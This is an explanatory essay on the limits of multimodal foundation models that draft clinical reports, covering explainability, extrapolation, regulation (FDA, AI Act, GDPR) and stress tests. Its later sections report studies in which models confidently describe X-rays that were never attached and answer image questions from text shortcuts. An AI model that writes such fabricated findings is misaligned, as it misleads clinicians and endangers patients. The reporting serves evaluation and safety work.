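# Explainability, extrapolation and multimodality as limits on using foundation models in clinical care

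## What foundation models do in clinical care

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt, or just prompt, for many tasks. The chatbots that answer questions, write code and describe photographs run on such models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is incomplete until somebody builds on it to do a particular job.

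Medicine is an obvious place to try foundation models because information about a patient comes in so many kinds. A doctor looks at a scan, the note that came with it, blood results and old letters. Each kind of input is a modality, and a multimodal model combines two or more of them to produce one output. Such models are hard to use on patients because their outputs are hard to explain, they may fail on patients unlike those they learned from, and it is hard to tell which input they relied on.

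Some hospitals use foundation models despite their limits, mostly for paperwork. Northwestern Medicine, a health system in Chicago, rolled out a model in 2024 that analyses scans and writes a report for a radiologist to check. Its chief of emergency radiology used to finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds and now takes about 45, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. That is one fast radiologist's estimate of time, and it doesn't cover missed findings. HOPPR (2026), an imaging software company, advertises a drafting tool that works with whichever image-and-text foundation model a practice picks.

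Radiologists also use language models to write the "impression", the short summary in a report. TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI* quotes a radiologist, in a practice of more than 300, who has used one for five years. AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note, are a third use. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, report that a growing number of clinicians use scribes day to day, though most of these tools handle only sound and text. Models that combine images and text, they add, are not yet in wide use in healthcare. (One of them works for a company that makes scribes.)

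### From pretraining to a medical model

Development has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model gets an enormous quantity of data with pieces missing and learns to fill them in. The missing piece is itself the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use far more of it than experts could annotate. Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 4 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

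The second stage is adaptation. The form that takes the least computation is a prompt, a written instruction that does not change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters by training the model further on narrower data.

*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google turned Gemma 3 into a medical model. Google first retrained the image-processing part on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, keeping general pictures in the mix to preserve the model's existing abilities. It then retrained the language part to work with the altered image part. The last round included reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

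About 32.6 million of those 33 million pairs were small patches of tissue slides. Another 231,483 were chest X-rays with reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a single Boston hospital. For the next version, *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists another 605,732 chest X-ray examples from a hospital system in India. The range and frequency of cases in such data make up the model's training distribution. The same report warns that the model is not meant to be deployed without clinical fine-tuning, so another developer is supposed to train it further before it is used in clinical care. A hospital that buys the final product therefore depends on the choices of at least two developers, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model it was built on.

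### How a scan becomes a paragraph

A typical multimodal model that writes about images has an image encoder, a projection and a language model. Gemma 3's published dimensions make the process easy to follow.

Software first resizes the scan to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder then divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*). For each patch, the encoder computes a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its surroundings. Averaging then reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256, each representing a block of 56 by 56 pixels. This process can lose detail, since X-ray detectors commonly produce images more than 2,000 pixels on a side. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* acknowledges that small objects can disappear when a high-resolution picture is resized to fit the fixed size. Google works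 around this by cutting the picture into several crops and encoding each one.

The 256 image vectors are the wrong length for the language model, which in this version represents each token as 2,560 numbers. A linear projection converts them to that length by multiplying them by a matrix of learned numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this step for Gemma 3 and a sister model. The language model can then process image vectors in the same sequence as words. *PaliGemma* (2024), which documents an earlier Google model, puts the image vectors first, then the prompt, then the output. In a hospital, the prompt would contain the referral note, any earlier reports and an instruction to write a new report.

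Then the writing starts. The sequence passes through 34 layers of calculation, in which the vectors at different positions repeatedly mix, and at the end the model assigns a probability to each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the tokens of the report, the probability of the whole report is a product:

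P(report) = P(w₁ | image, text) × P(w₂ | image, text, w₁) × P(w₃ | image, text, w₁, w₂) × …

The model calculates each word's factor in that product from the scan, the note, the old reports and the words already written, all in a single calculation, so a reader can't tell from a finished sentence which of these inputs produced it. The basic procedure also doesn't check each sentence against the scan before starting the next.

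Some newer models have no visual encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, feeds patches of pixels directly into the language model, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026).

### How this differs from older medical AI

Older medical AI does much less and is easier for hospitals to test and adjust. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, sum up the approach as "one model for one clinical objective". Such a model takes a chest X-ray and always returns the same kind of output, such as a score for a collapsed lung, so testers know exactly what a right answer looks like. The hospital can also choose the score that triggers an alert, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases, or the reverse.

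Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says these tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to sort the true detections from the false ones (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

A drafted report has no fixed content. One draft may mention a rib fracture, another may compare the heart with last year's X-ray, and the same model may answer a question about drug doses if asked. A drafted report also usually has no threshold to adjust. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues point out that regulators classify medical software by its intended use (the stated purpose, users, patients and setting), which works poorly for a model that can shift between roles. Baydili and colleagues add that the sources of uncertainty change. Besides the usual doubts about any trained model, a hospital has to ask what went into pretraining,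 how the developer adapted the model, and whether its general learning carries over to the clinical task.

### A hospital with a decision to make

In a hypothetical case, a vendor offers a hospital a model that drafts chest X-ray reports from the image, the referral note ("cough and fever for three days") and the patient's earlier records, including old X-ray reports. A radiologist would compare each draft with the image, correct it and sign it. The department has a backlog, and the sample drafts read well. The hospital has to decide whether to use the drafts in care at all, for which patients, what evidence it wants first, and what would make it switch the model off.

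Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research built UniRG-CXR, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, and describe it in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. They started from a general open model and trained it on more than 560,000 X-ray studies from over 80 institutions. It takes the current image, the reason for the examination and, where they exist, the most recent earlier image and report. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the phrasing of reports more than their clinical content, so they added reinforcement learning. The score it uses rises when a draft agrees with the radiologist's report and falls with each clinical error that a second language model counts.

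Four radiologists then rated drafts from several models from 1 to 5. UniRG-CXR came first with 3.92 overall, against 3.77 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a general model from 2025. The radiologists agreed only moderately (0.54), so a gap that small doesn't mean much. UniRG-CXR's error count is more worrying, averaging about 2.5 per draft, including 0.875 clinically significant omissions. Liu and colleagues conclude that radiologists must keep checking the output.

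The hospital needs four measures to count errors among its own patients. Suppose it looks at one finding, pneumonia, in 1,000 emergency patients, and two radiologists with access to later test results determine who had it. All numbers are illustrative.

| Illustrative numbers | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports pneumonia | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Draft does not report pneumonia | 10 | 855 | 865 |
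| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the draft catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without it whom the draft correctly leaves clear: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all patients who have the condition: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of positive drafts that are right: 90 of 135, or 67%.

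A radiologist with a draft on the screen cares most about the last of these, and it depends heavily on who the patients are:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the same model is used in a clinic that X-rays people before routine surgery, where (again as an illustration) only 20 in 1,000 have pneumonia. If sensitivity and specificity hold, which is a generous assumption, the drafts will correctly report 18 cases and falsely report 49. The positive predictive value drops to 27%, so nearly three in four of the model's pneumonia reports are wrong. A vendor's figure from a sicker population would have been of very little use to the clinic.

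A drafting model needs a table like this for every important finding. Some mistakes, such as naming the wrong lung or claiming an improvement since the last film, don't fit neatly into any of these tables.

### The challenges in the 2021 Stanford report

Section 3.1.3 of the Stanford report includes explainability, extrapolation and multimodality among the challenges for foundation models in healthcare and biomedicine. The report is five years old, and parts of it read as dated.

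Bommasani and colleagues observed that medical data differ in type (text, images, molecules), scale (from a gene to a population) and style (professional and lay language). They criticized developers for building a separate model for each modality, so that no model learned from several jointly. This criticism is out of date for images and text, which Gemma 3, MedGemma and UniRG-CXR all combine. The difficulty now is determining which input the model used.

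They described explainability as "providing evidence and logical steps for decision making", and wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, requires it. They wanted it so that clinicians could resolve disagreements with the system and patients could give informed consent. Training objectives did not include it at the time, but some now do in a limited way. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) presents an X-ray model that writes out its reasoning along with the report and points to the relevant regions of the image. But a language model wrote the training examples of that reasoning by working backward from finished reports. The X-ray model therefore learns to write text that reads like an explanation, and it is still unknown whether that text describes the model's own calculation.

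Extrapolation means producing outputs for cases that the training data barely covered or did not cover at all. The Stanford group considered both laboratory and clinical cases, including new assays, new kinds of microscope and a new disease such as COVID-19. They granted that GPT-3, then the best-known language model, showed some ability to extrapolate, but they called the mechanism unclear. In a hospital, an everyday case might be a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

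The section also lists a fourth challenge, legal and ethical regulation. There, the group asked that a model report its uncertainty or refer uncertain cases to an expert.

The three challenges make one another worse. Each extra input is another thing that can be unfamiliar. Suppose, for illustration, that the image, the note and the records are each of a familiar kind for 95 patients in 100, independently of one another. All three are then familiar for only about 86. Even then the combination may be new, as when an ordinary X-ray is paired with an ordinary note that belongs to another patient. Extra inputs also multiply the possible reasons for an output. The draft might report pneumonia because of a shadow on the X-ray, because the note mentions fever, or because last month's report said pneumonia, and any of seven combinations of the three inputs could have been enough. An explanation has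 to identify the right one, and a clinician needs it most when the case is unfamiliar and experience with the model helps least. Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and MedGemma, all models from 2024 and 2025, a patient's earlier image and report. The new drafts scored barely better than a copy of the old report, though UniRG-CXR did clearly better than copying. A model that relies on the old report will do well when a patient's lungs have not changed and poorly when they have.

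## Why clinicians, regulators and patients ask for explanations

People who call for "explainable" models often want either an explanation of why a model gave a particular output for a particular patient, or transparency about the model as a whole, such as its training data, test results and known limits. A vendor can provide transparency by sharing documents it already has, but it may be unable to explain even one sentence the model drafted. A hospital that asks for an explainable model without saying which it means will therefore probably get those documents rather than explanations of individual outputs.

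### What each party has to decide

A radiologist reviewing a model's draft report has to catch any errors in it. She can use test results to decide how suspicious to be in general. Among the 1,000 illustrative emergency patients, one in three drafts that reported pneumonia was wrong, but she can't work out from information about the model as a whole whether the draft in front of her is one of them. For that she needs an explanation of the draft, or some other way to tell good drafts from bad.

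A regulator decides on a model for all patients at once, before any of them arrives. It needs to know whom the vendor tested the model on, what errors the model made and in which groups of patients they clustered. These are matters of transparency. Explanations help a regulator mainly when many are examined together. If a sample of them showed that a model recognised pneumonia partly from the marks of a portable scanner, which hospitals use for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room, a good test result would be much less reassuring. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the data without being medically relevant.

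Patients need different information at different times. When deciding whether to accept a model's involvement in their care, they want to know that the hospital uses it, how often it errs and who checks it. A patient who has had the wrong treatment wants to know what happened in their own case. A published error rate doesn't help with that complaint because it doesn't show whether the model's report on them was wrong.

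A hospital investigating harm needs to know why the model made an error and whether it makes similar errors in other cases. It also needs records, because investigators cannot rerun the case without them. If a model's draft report missed a collapsed lung and the radiologist signed it, the records have to show which version of the model wrote the draft, which inputs actually reached it and what the radiologist changed.

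### One sentence with several possible sources

Multimodal models make explanations more important because the same sentence can be very useful or useless, depending on which input it came from. For example, a model's draft X-ray report for the patient with "cough and fever for three days" might describe patchy shadowing at the base of the right lung, in keeping with pneumonia. The emergency doctor already knows about the fever and ordered the X-ray to get separate evidence, so the finding helps her only if the model drew it from the image rather than from the symptoms.

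Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much the source matters. Before anyone considers the symptoms, the chance of pneumonia is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose cough and fever triple the odds, which raises the chance to 25%. A genuine reading of the image, with the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity used earlier, multiplies the odds by 90% ÷ 5%, or 18:

odds of pneumonia = (1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 18 = 6, a chance of about 86%

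If the model instead inferred pneumonia from the words "cough and fever", the draft adds nothing to what the doctor knew, and the chance is still 25%. She would read exactly the same sentence either way. If she takes it for a reading of the image, she counts the fever twice and treats a one-in-four chance as six in seven. (The sum assumes that symptoms and X-ray appearances are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, which is only roughly true of real patients.)

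An older model that takes only the image can misread it, but at least everybody knows what it read.

How to fix an error also depends on its source. If the model misread a blurred film, the radiographer can take another. If the sentence came from an old report filed under the wrong patient, a new film won't help, and the next draft may repeat the mistake until the hospital corrects the record. In that case, an explanation that only highlights part of the image would be useless or even misleading, because the sentence did not come from the image.

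### The argument for requiring explanations

Set out in steps, the argument for a requirement runs like this:

1. A clinician signs the report and must be able to reject a wrong draft.
2. Some drafts will be wrong, and overall error rates do not reveal which.
3. A wrong draft can read as well as a right one, so the text alone does not give it away.
4. An explanation reveals what the output rested on, and the clinician can compare that with the patient.
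5. Nothing else available does this well enough.
6. So a hospital should not use a model on patients unless the model comes with explanations of its outputs.

Most people would agree that drafts contain errors and that clinicians should catch them. The argument for explanations depends on whether they expose those errors and whether a simpler method would be enough.

A radiologist can often check a model's draft report by looking at the film. She does not need the model's reasons to see that there is no shadow at the right lung base. But if she has to read every film afresh before trusting the draft, she loses much of the time the model saves. The case for an explanation is much stronger for outputs that nobody can check against today's image, such as a forecast of which patients will deteriorate next week.

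In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London objects more broadly that medicine already accepts effective treatments whose mechanism is unknown. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and patients would have been worse off if doctors had waited for the mechanism. By the same reasoning, a hospital should demand good evidence that the model's drafts are accurate rather than an explanation of how it produces them.

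I think this is right about mechanisms, but it leaves a problem with unusual patients.

 

Validation, which tests a model against known answers, yields averages, and an average can almost completely hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 test patients are typical and the model drafts 96% of their reports correctly. The other 20 have had a lung removed, and the model gets half of their reports right. Overall accuracy is 95%, and it would still be 94% if the model got all 20 wrong. Testing those 20 separately gives only a rough estimate, because with 10 correct out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

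Drugs have the same weakness, since doctors can't be sure from a trial average how the next patient will respond. But a doctor who starts a drug can often monitor the patient and stop it, whereas a tumour missing from a signed report may go unnoticed for months.

This reply to London exposes a gap in validation but does not show that explanations fill it, because an explanation method can also fail on the patient with one lung. A hospital could instead test the model on more such patients, or not use it for them.

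*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi et al., 2021) disputes the idea that explanations expose errors, and argues that current methods cannot justify individual decisions. If this is right, requiring explanations could make matters worse, because a radiologist who sees a convincing explanation for a wrong draft has a new reason to sign it. The objection is to the methods of 2021, not to explanations in general, so it has to be tested again on each new method by checking whether the explanations match what determined the output.

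Neither objection resolves the patient's complaint. However accurate the model is on average, a patient whose file contains somebody else's X-ray report needs to know that it influenced the draft, so that they can say the report isn't theirs.

A hospital has good reason to insist on an explanation when the clinician cannot check the model's output directly, or when the output's value depends on which input it came from, but it should give the explanation no weight until someone has tested it. For an ordinary finding that a radiologist can confirm on the film, strong evidence that the model is accurate in similar patients may be enough without an explanation.

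### United States: explain the basis or face device regulation

American law links explanation to whether software counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version is dated 29 January 2026, and *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the text.

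Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

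For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the vendor state the software's intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs and the quality required of them. The vendor should also describe in plain language how it developed the software, what data it relied on and how the software performed in clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients. In addition to this transparency about the software, the FDA recommends that the output give relevant information about the individual patient and flag what is unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The FDA does not accept complexity or trade secrecy as a reason to leave out the background. The recommendations do not bind vendors, who may meet the criterion in another way.

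One of the FDA's examples in the Innolitics transcript comes close to requiring a real explanation. A hypothetical product reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly states the intended use. It still fails because the vendor has not adequately disclosed the inputs or given details such as how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, and because the clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. Those variables relate to a single output, so better documentation of the model would not reveal them.

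A vendor can either open the basis of its product's recommendations to review or accept regulation as a device. Without that review, the product becomes what Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls "device" software, and the vendor may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA does not forbid such a product, and this guidance does not settle what explanation, if any, a device must provide.

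The vendor of the chest X-ray model has no such choice, because the model analyses a medical image and fails the first criterion. Even a perfect explanation would not exempt it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary, with a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to review and finalise. If the same software also analyses the image to generate the findings, it remains a device under FDA oversight. Tools that write a report's "impression" may therefore avoid enforcement of the device rules while the hospital's drafting model remains subject to them.

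Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, however good its explanation is. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Earlier guidance placed this point under the third criterion, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) by Covington, another law firm. Covington adds that the FDA has still not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

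The FDA's reasoning about time applies to the drafting model even though the exemption does not. Drafts save the radiologist at Northwestern about half a minute per X-ray, and he could easily use up that time if he had to read and weigh an explanation for each finding.

### European Union: what the AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes between the provider (here the vendor) and the deployer (here the hospital). Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to official EU advice on medical AI, most AI devices that need an outside assessor's approval are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act. The drafting model would probably be one of them.

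*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the intended purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", performance in specific groups of patients and information about the training data. The provider must also describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The Article leaves room for dispute here, because a provider whose model has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, and the hospital could answer that it still has to be able to interpret the output.

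*Article 14*, in the same Commission edition, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article gives "interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what overseers may take into account, but doesn't require any particular tool. In a hospital, a radiologist must therefore be free to reject a draft and able to recognise when to do so. A vendor might achieve this with an explanation, or with good training and clear warnings.

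These duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which lists product laws, including those on medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of that annex to ease the burden on manufacturers, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported.

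The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system, which seems to be what a patient would want. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A wrong diagnosis could meet these conditions.

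But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices as such are not on that list. Two entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* come close to clinical care. One covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. The other covers systems used for emergency calls, emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage.

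The Commission's examples in *Essential Services* show how narrow the overlap is. A system that prioritises emergency-department patients counts as high-risk under Annex III if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnostic function. A model that drafts findings from a chest X-ray performs such a function, so Article 86 does not appear to cover the hospital's model in ordinary diagnostic use. Oddly, a patient denied treatment by a public authority on the basis of an AI eligibility check may have a right to an explanation under the Act, while a patient wrongly diagnosed from an AI-drafted report does not.

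Even within Annex III, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An AlgoSoc opinion piece argues that this makes Article 86 secondary to the right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### The GDPR and the 2025 ruling

The Stanford report's claim that the GDPR requires explainability was too broad. The GDPR includes a right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court clarified in February 2025, but the right applies only to fully automated decisions.

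In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute that began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the assessment company gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked what the company had to tell her under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

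The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that people cannot contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation even if the calculation is complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

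For this kind of profiling, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. The hospital could do the same for the X-ray model by removing "fever" from the referral note, running the model again and checking whether "pneumonia" disappears from the draft. On a natural reading, the words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the output rather than a story that merely sounds right.

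The right to an explanation in the 2025 ruling depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A radiologist who compares each AI-generated draft with the image and corrects it is making the decision herself, so the right would not normally apply. The patient can still ask for a copy of their data.

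A radiologist's signature may not be enough to keep the hospital outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a score as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Neither case concerned medicine, and a court might well see a radiologist differently from a phone company. But if the hospital's records showed that radiologists signed nearly every draft unchanged within seconds, a patient's lawyer could argue that the decisions were solely automated. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would also face the GDPR's tighter restrictions on such decisions when they are based on health data.

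### How much of the law is about explanation

| Provision | What it mainly asks for | Does it reach the X-ray drafting model? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, fourth criterion | Transparency, plus some explanation of the individual recommendation | No. The model analyses images, so it is a device anyway |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency, with information on explaining outputs "where applicable" | Probably, from August 2028 |
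| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight by people who can interpret and override outputs | Probably, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a decision and of the AI system's role in it | Not in ordinary diagnostic use |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explanation of how the system used a person's data | Only if the decision is solely automated |

The legal provisions most likely to apply to the drafting model mainly require transparency. Those that require an explanation of an individual result mostly don't apply to it, either because it reads images or because a radiologist signs the report. So a hospital can't rely on the law to find out whether "pneumonia" came from the film or from the referral note. It has to require such explanations in the contract, along with a log of the inputs and model version behind every draft, and it has to test whether the explanations are true.

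## Testing whether a model uses the image, the text or both

A hospital can learn much about which inputs a model uses, without looking inside it, by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and comparing the new output with the old one. If the draft still reports pneumonia after staff remove the X-ray, the model did not need the X-ray to write that sentence. Staff can also swap the X-ray for one that supports a different finding, pair an image with a note that contradicts it, and test the model with the kinds of missing, old and misfiled data found in a busy department.

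### Taking the image away

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each change for five of the models. (The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did badly with or without images.)

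| Stress test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, NEJM | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| 1. Image removed, JAMA | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| 2. Image removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
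| 3. Options reordered, no image | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
| 3. Options reordered, with image | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
| 4. All wrong options replaced, no image | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 33.7 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| 4. All wrong options replaced, with image | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 58.9 → 85.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
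| 5. Image swapped, 40 questions | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

In stress test 1, GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM questions and fewer than 4 on the JAMA questions. Much of that difference comes from the questions themselves. Clinicians who rated both sets judged that most of the JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone. A small drop is therefore weak evidence about a model unless the questions require the image.

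Stress test 2 uses 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, but most of the models scored between 33% and 38% without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. This put it last in the ranking, although a hospital would want a model to refuse in that situation.

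GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 questions correctly with the image (66.28%) and 66 without it (37.71%).

plain ratio = 37.71 ÷ 66.28 = 0.57

ratio above chance = (37.71 − 20) ÷ (66.28 − 20) = 17.71 ÷ 46.28 = 0.38

The two ratios differ because random guessing would get about 35 questions right in either condition. The plain ratio counts those 35 as retained performance, so even a model that learned nothing from the text would score 20% ÷ 66.28%, or 0.30. Subtracting 35 from both counts leaves 31 correct answers out of 81. The corrected ratio is better here, but it makes no sense for a model that refuses to answer. GPT-4o would get −0.63, so testers have to count refusals separately.

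Neither ratio measures the share of answers that came from the text when the image was present, since a model might use the image when it has one and rely on the text alone only when it doesn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that its own method, comparing answers with and without the image, gives only a proxy, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the image contributed to it. A more detailed test considers the model's confidence as well as its choice. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) compares how strongly a model supports the same answer with the real image, with no image, and with black, noisy or blurred images. If support hardly falls without the real image, the answer gets a high risk score.

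Stress tests 3 and 4 were used to examine how models answer questions correctly from the text alone. In stress test 3, reordering the answer options led GPT-5 to get ten fewer questions right without the image and eight more right with it. Gu and colleagues think the gain of eight may be random variation, in which case much of the loss of ten could be too. Stress test 4 gave a clearer result. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to exactly 20%, although the right answer was still on the list. So it had not simply memorised which answer goes with which question. It more likely used patterns across the whole set of options, such as which diagnosis tends to appear with which wrong answers. With the image, the same change made the questions much easier, since the new wrong options didn't fit the picture.

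Another test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". A cautious model without the image would choose "Unknown", but GPT-5 instead got more questions right (42.9%), apparently because it had one fewer decoy to rule out.

### Describing an X-ray that isn't there

A drafting model writes prose instead of choosing from a list of options, so it can describe things that do not exist. *Mirage*, a Stanford study (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), uses "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model was never given. The study distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it was given.

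The Phantom-0 test consists of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, with no image attached. One question is, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 was also given a request almost identical to one a hospital would make, to interpret a chest X-ray, but with no X-ray attached. It wrote a report in the standard format, with clear lungs, a normal heart and no acute abnormality.

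The same models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces that other software uses. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought mirages back in the apps. A hospital's system would normally use the programming interface and might well state the number of attachments automatically.

Asadi and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, pathology slide and skin mole, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often overall, and heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were frequent. Some of this bias towards disease may come from the prompt, since people who ask for a diagnosis usually have something wrong with them. If a patient's X-ray failed to upload, a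 model could raise a false alarm or give false reassurance, as when GPT-5 reported clear lungs.

To find out how much mirages could inflate test results, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

Without images, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six public tests. The range by test was 60% to 99%, with the medical tests near the top. This is again the plain ratio, so chance inflates it. VQA-RAD, one of the medical tests, consisted here of 430 yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get half of them right on average. If a model scored 70% with images (an illustrative figure), guessing alone would give it a mirage score of 71%. Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added. The same is true of GPT-5 on the 175 questions, at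 37.7 points against 28.6, but the order reverses when the 20 points expected from chance are subtracted from the 37.7.

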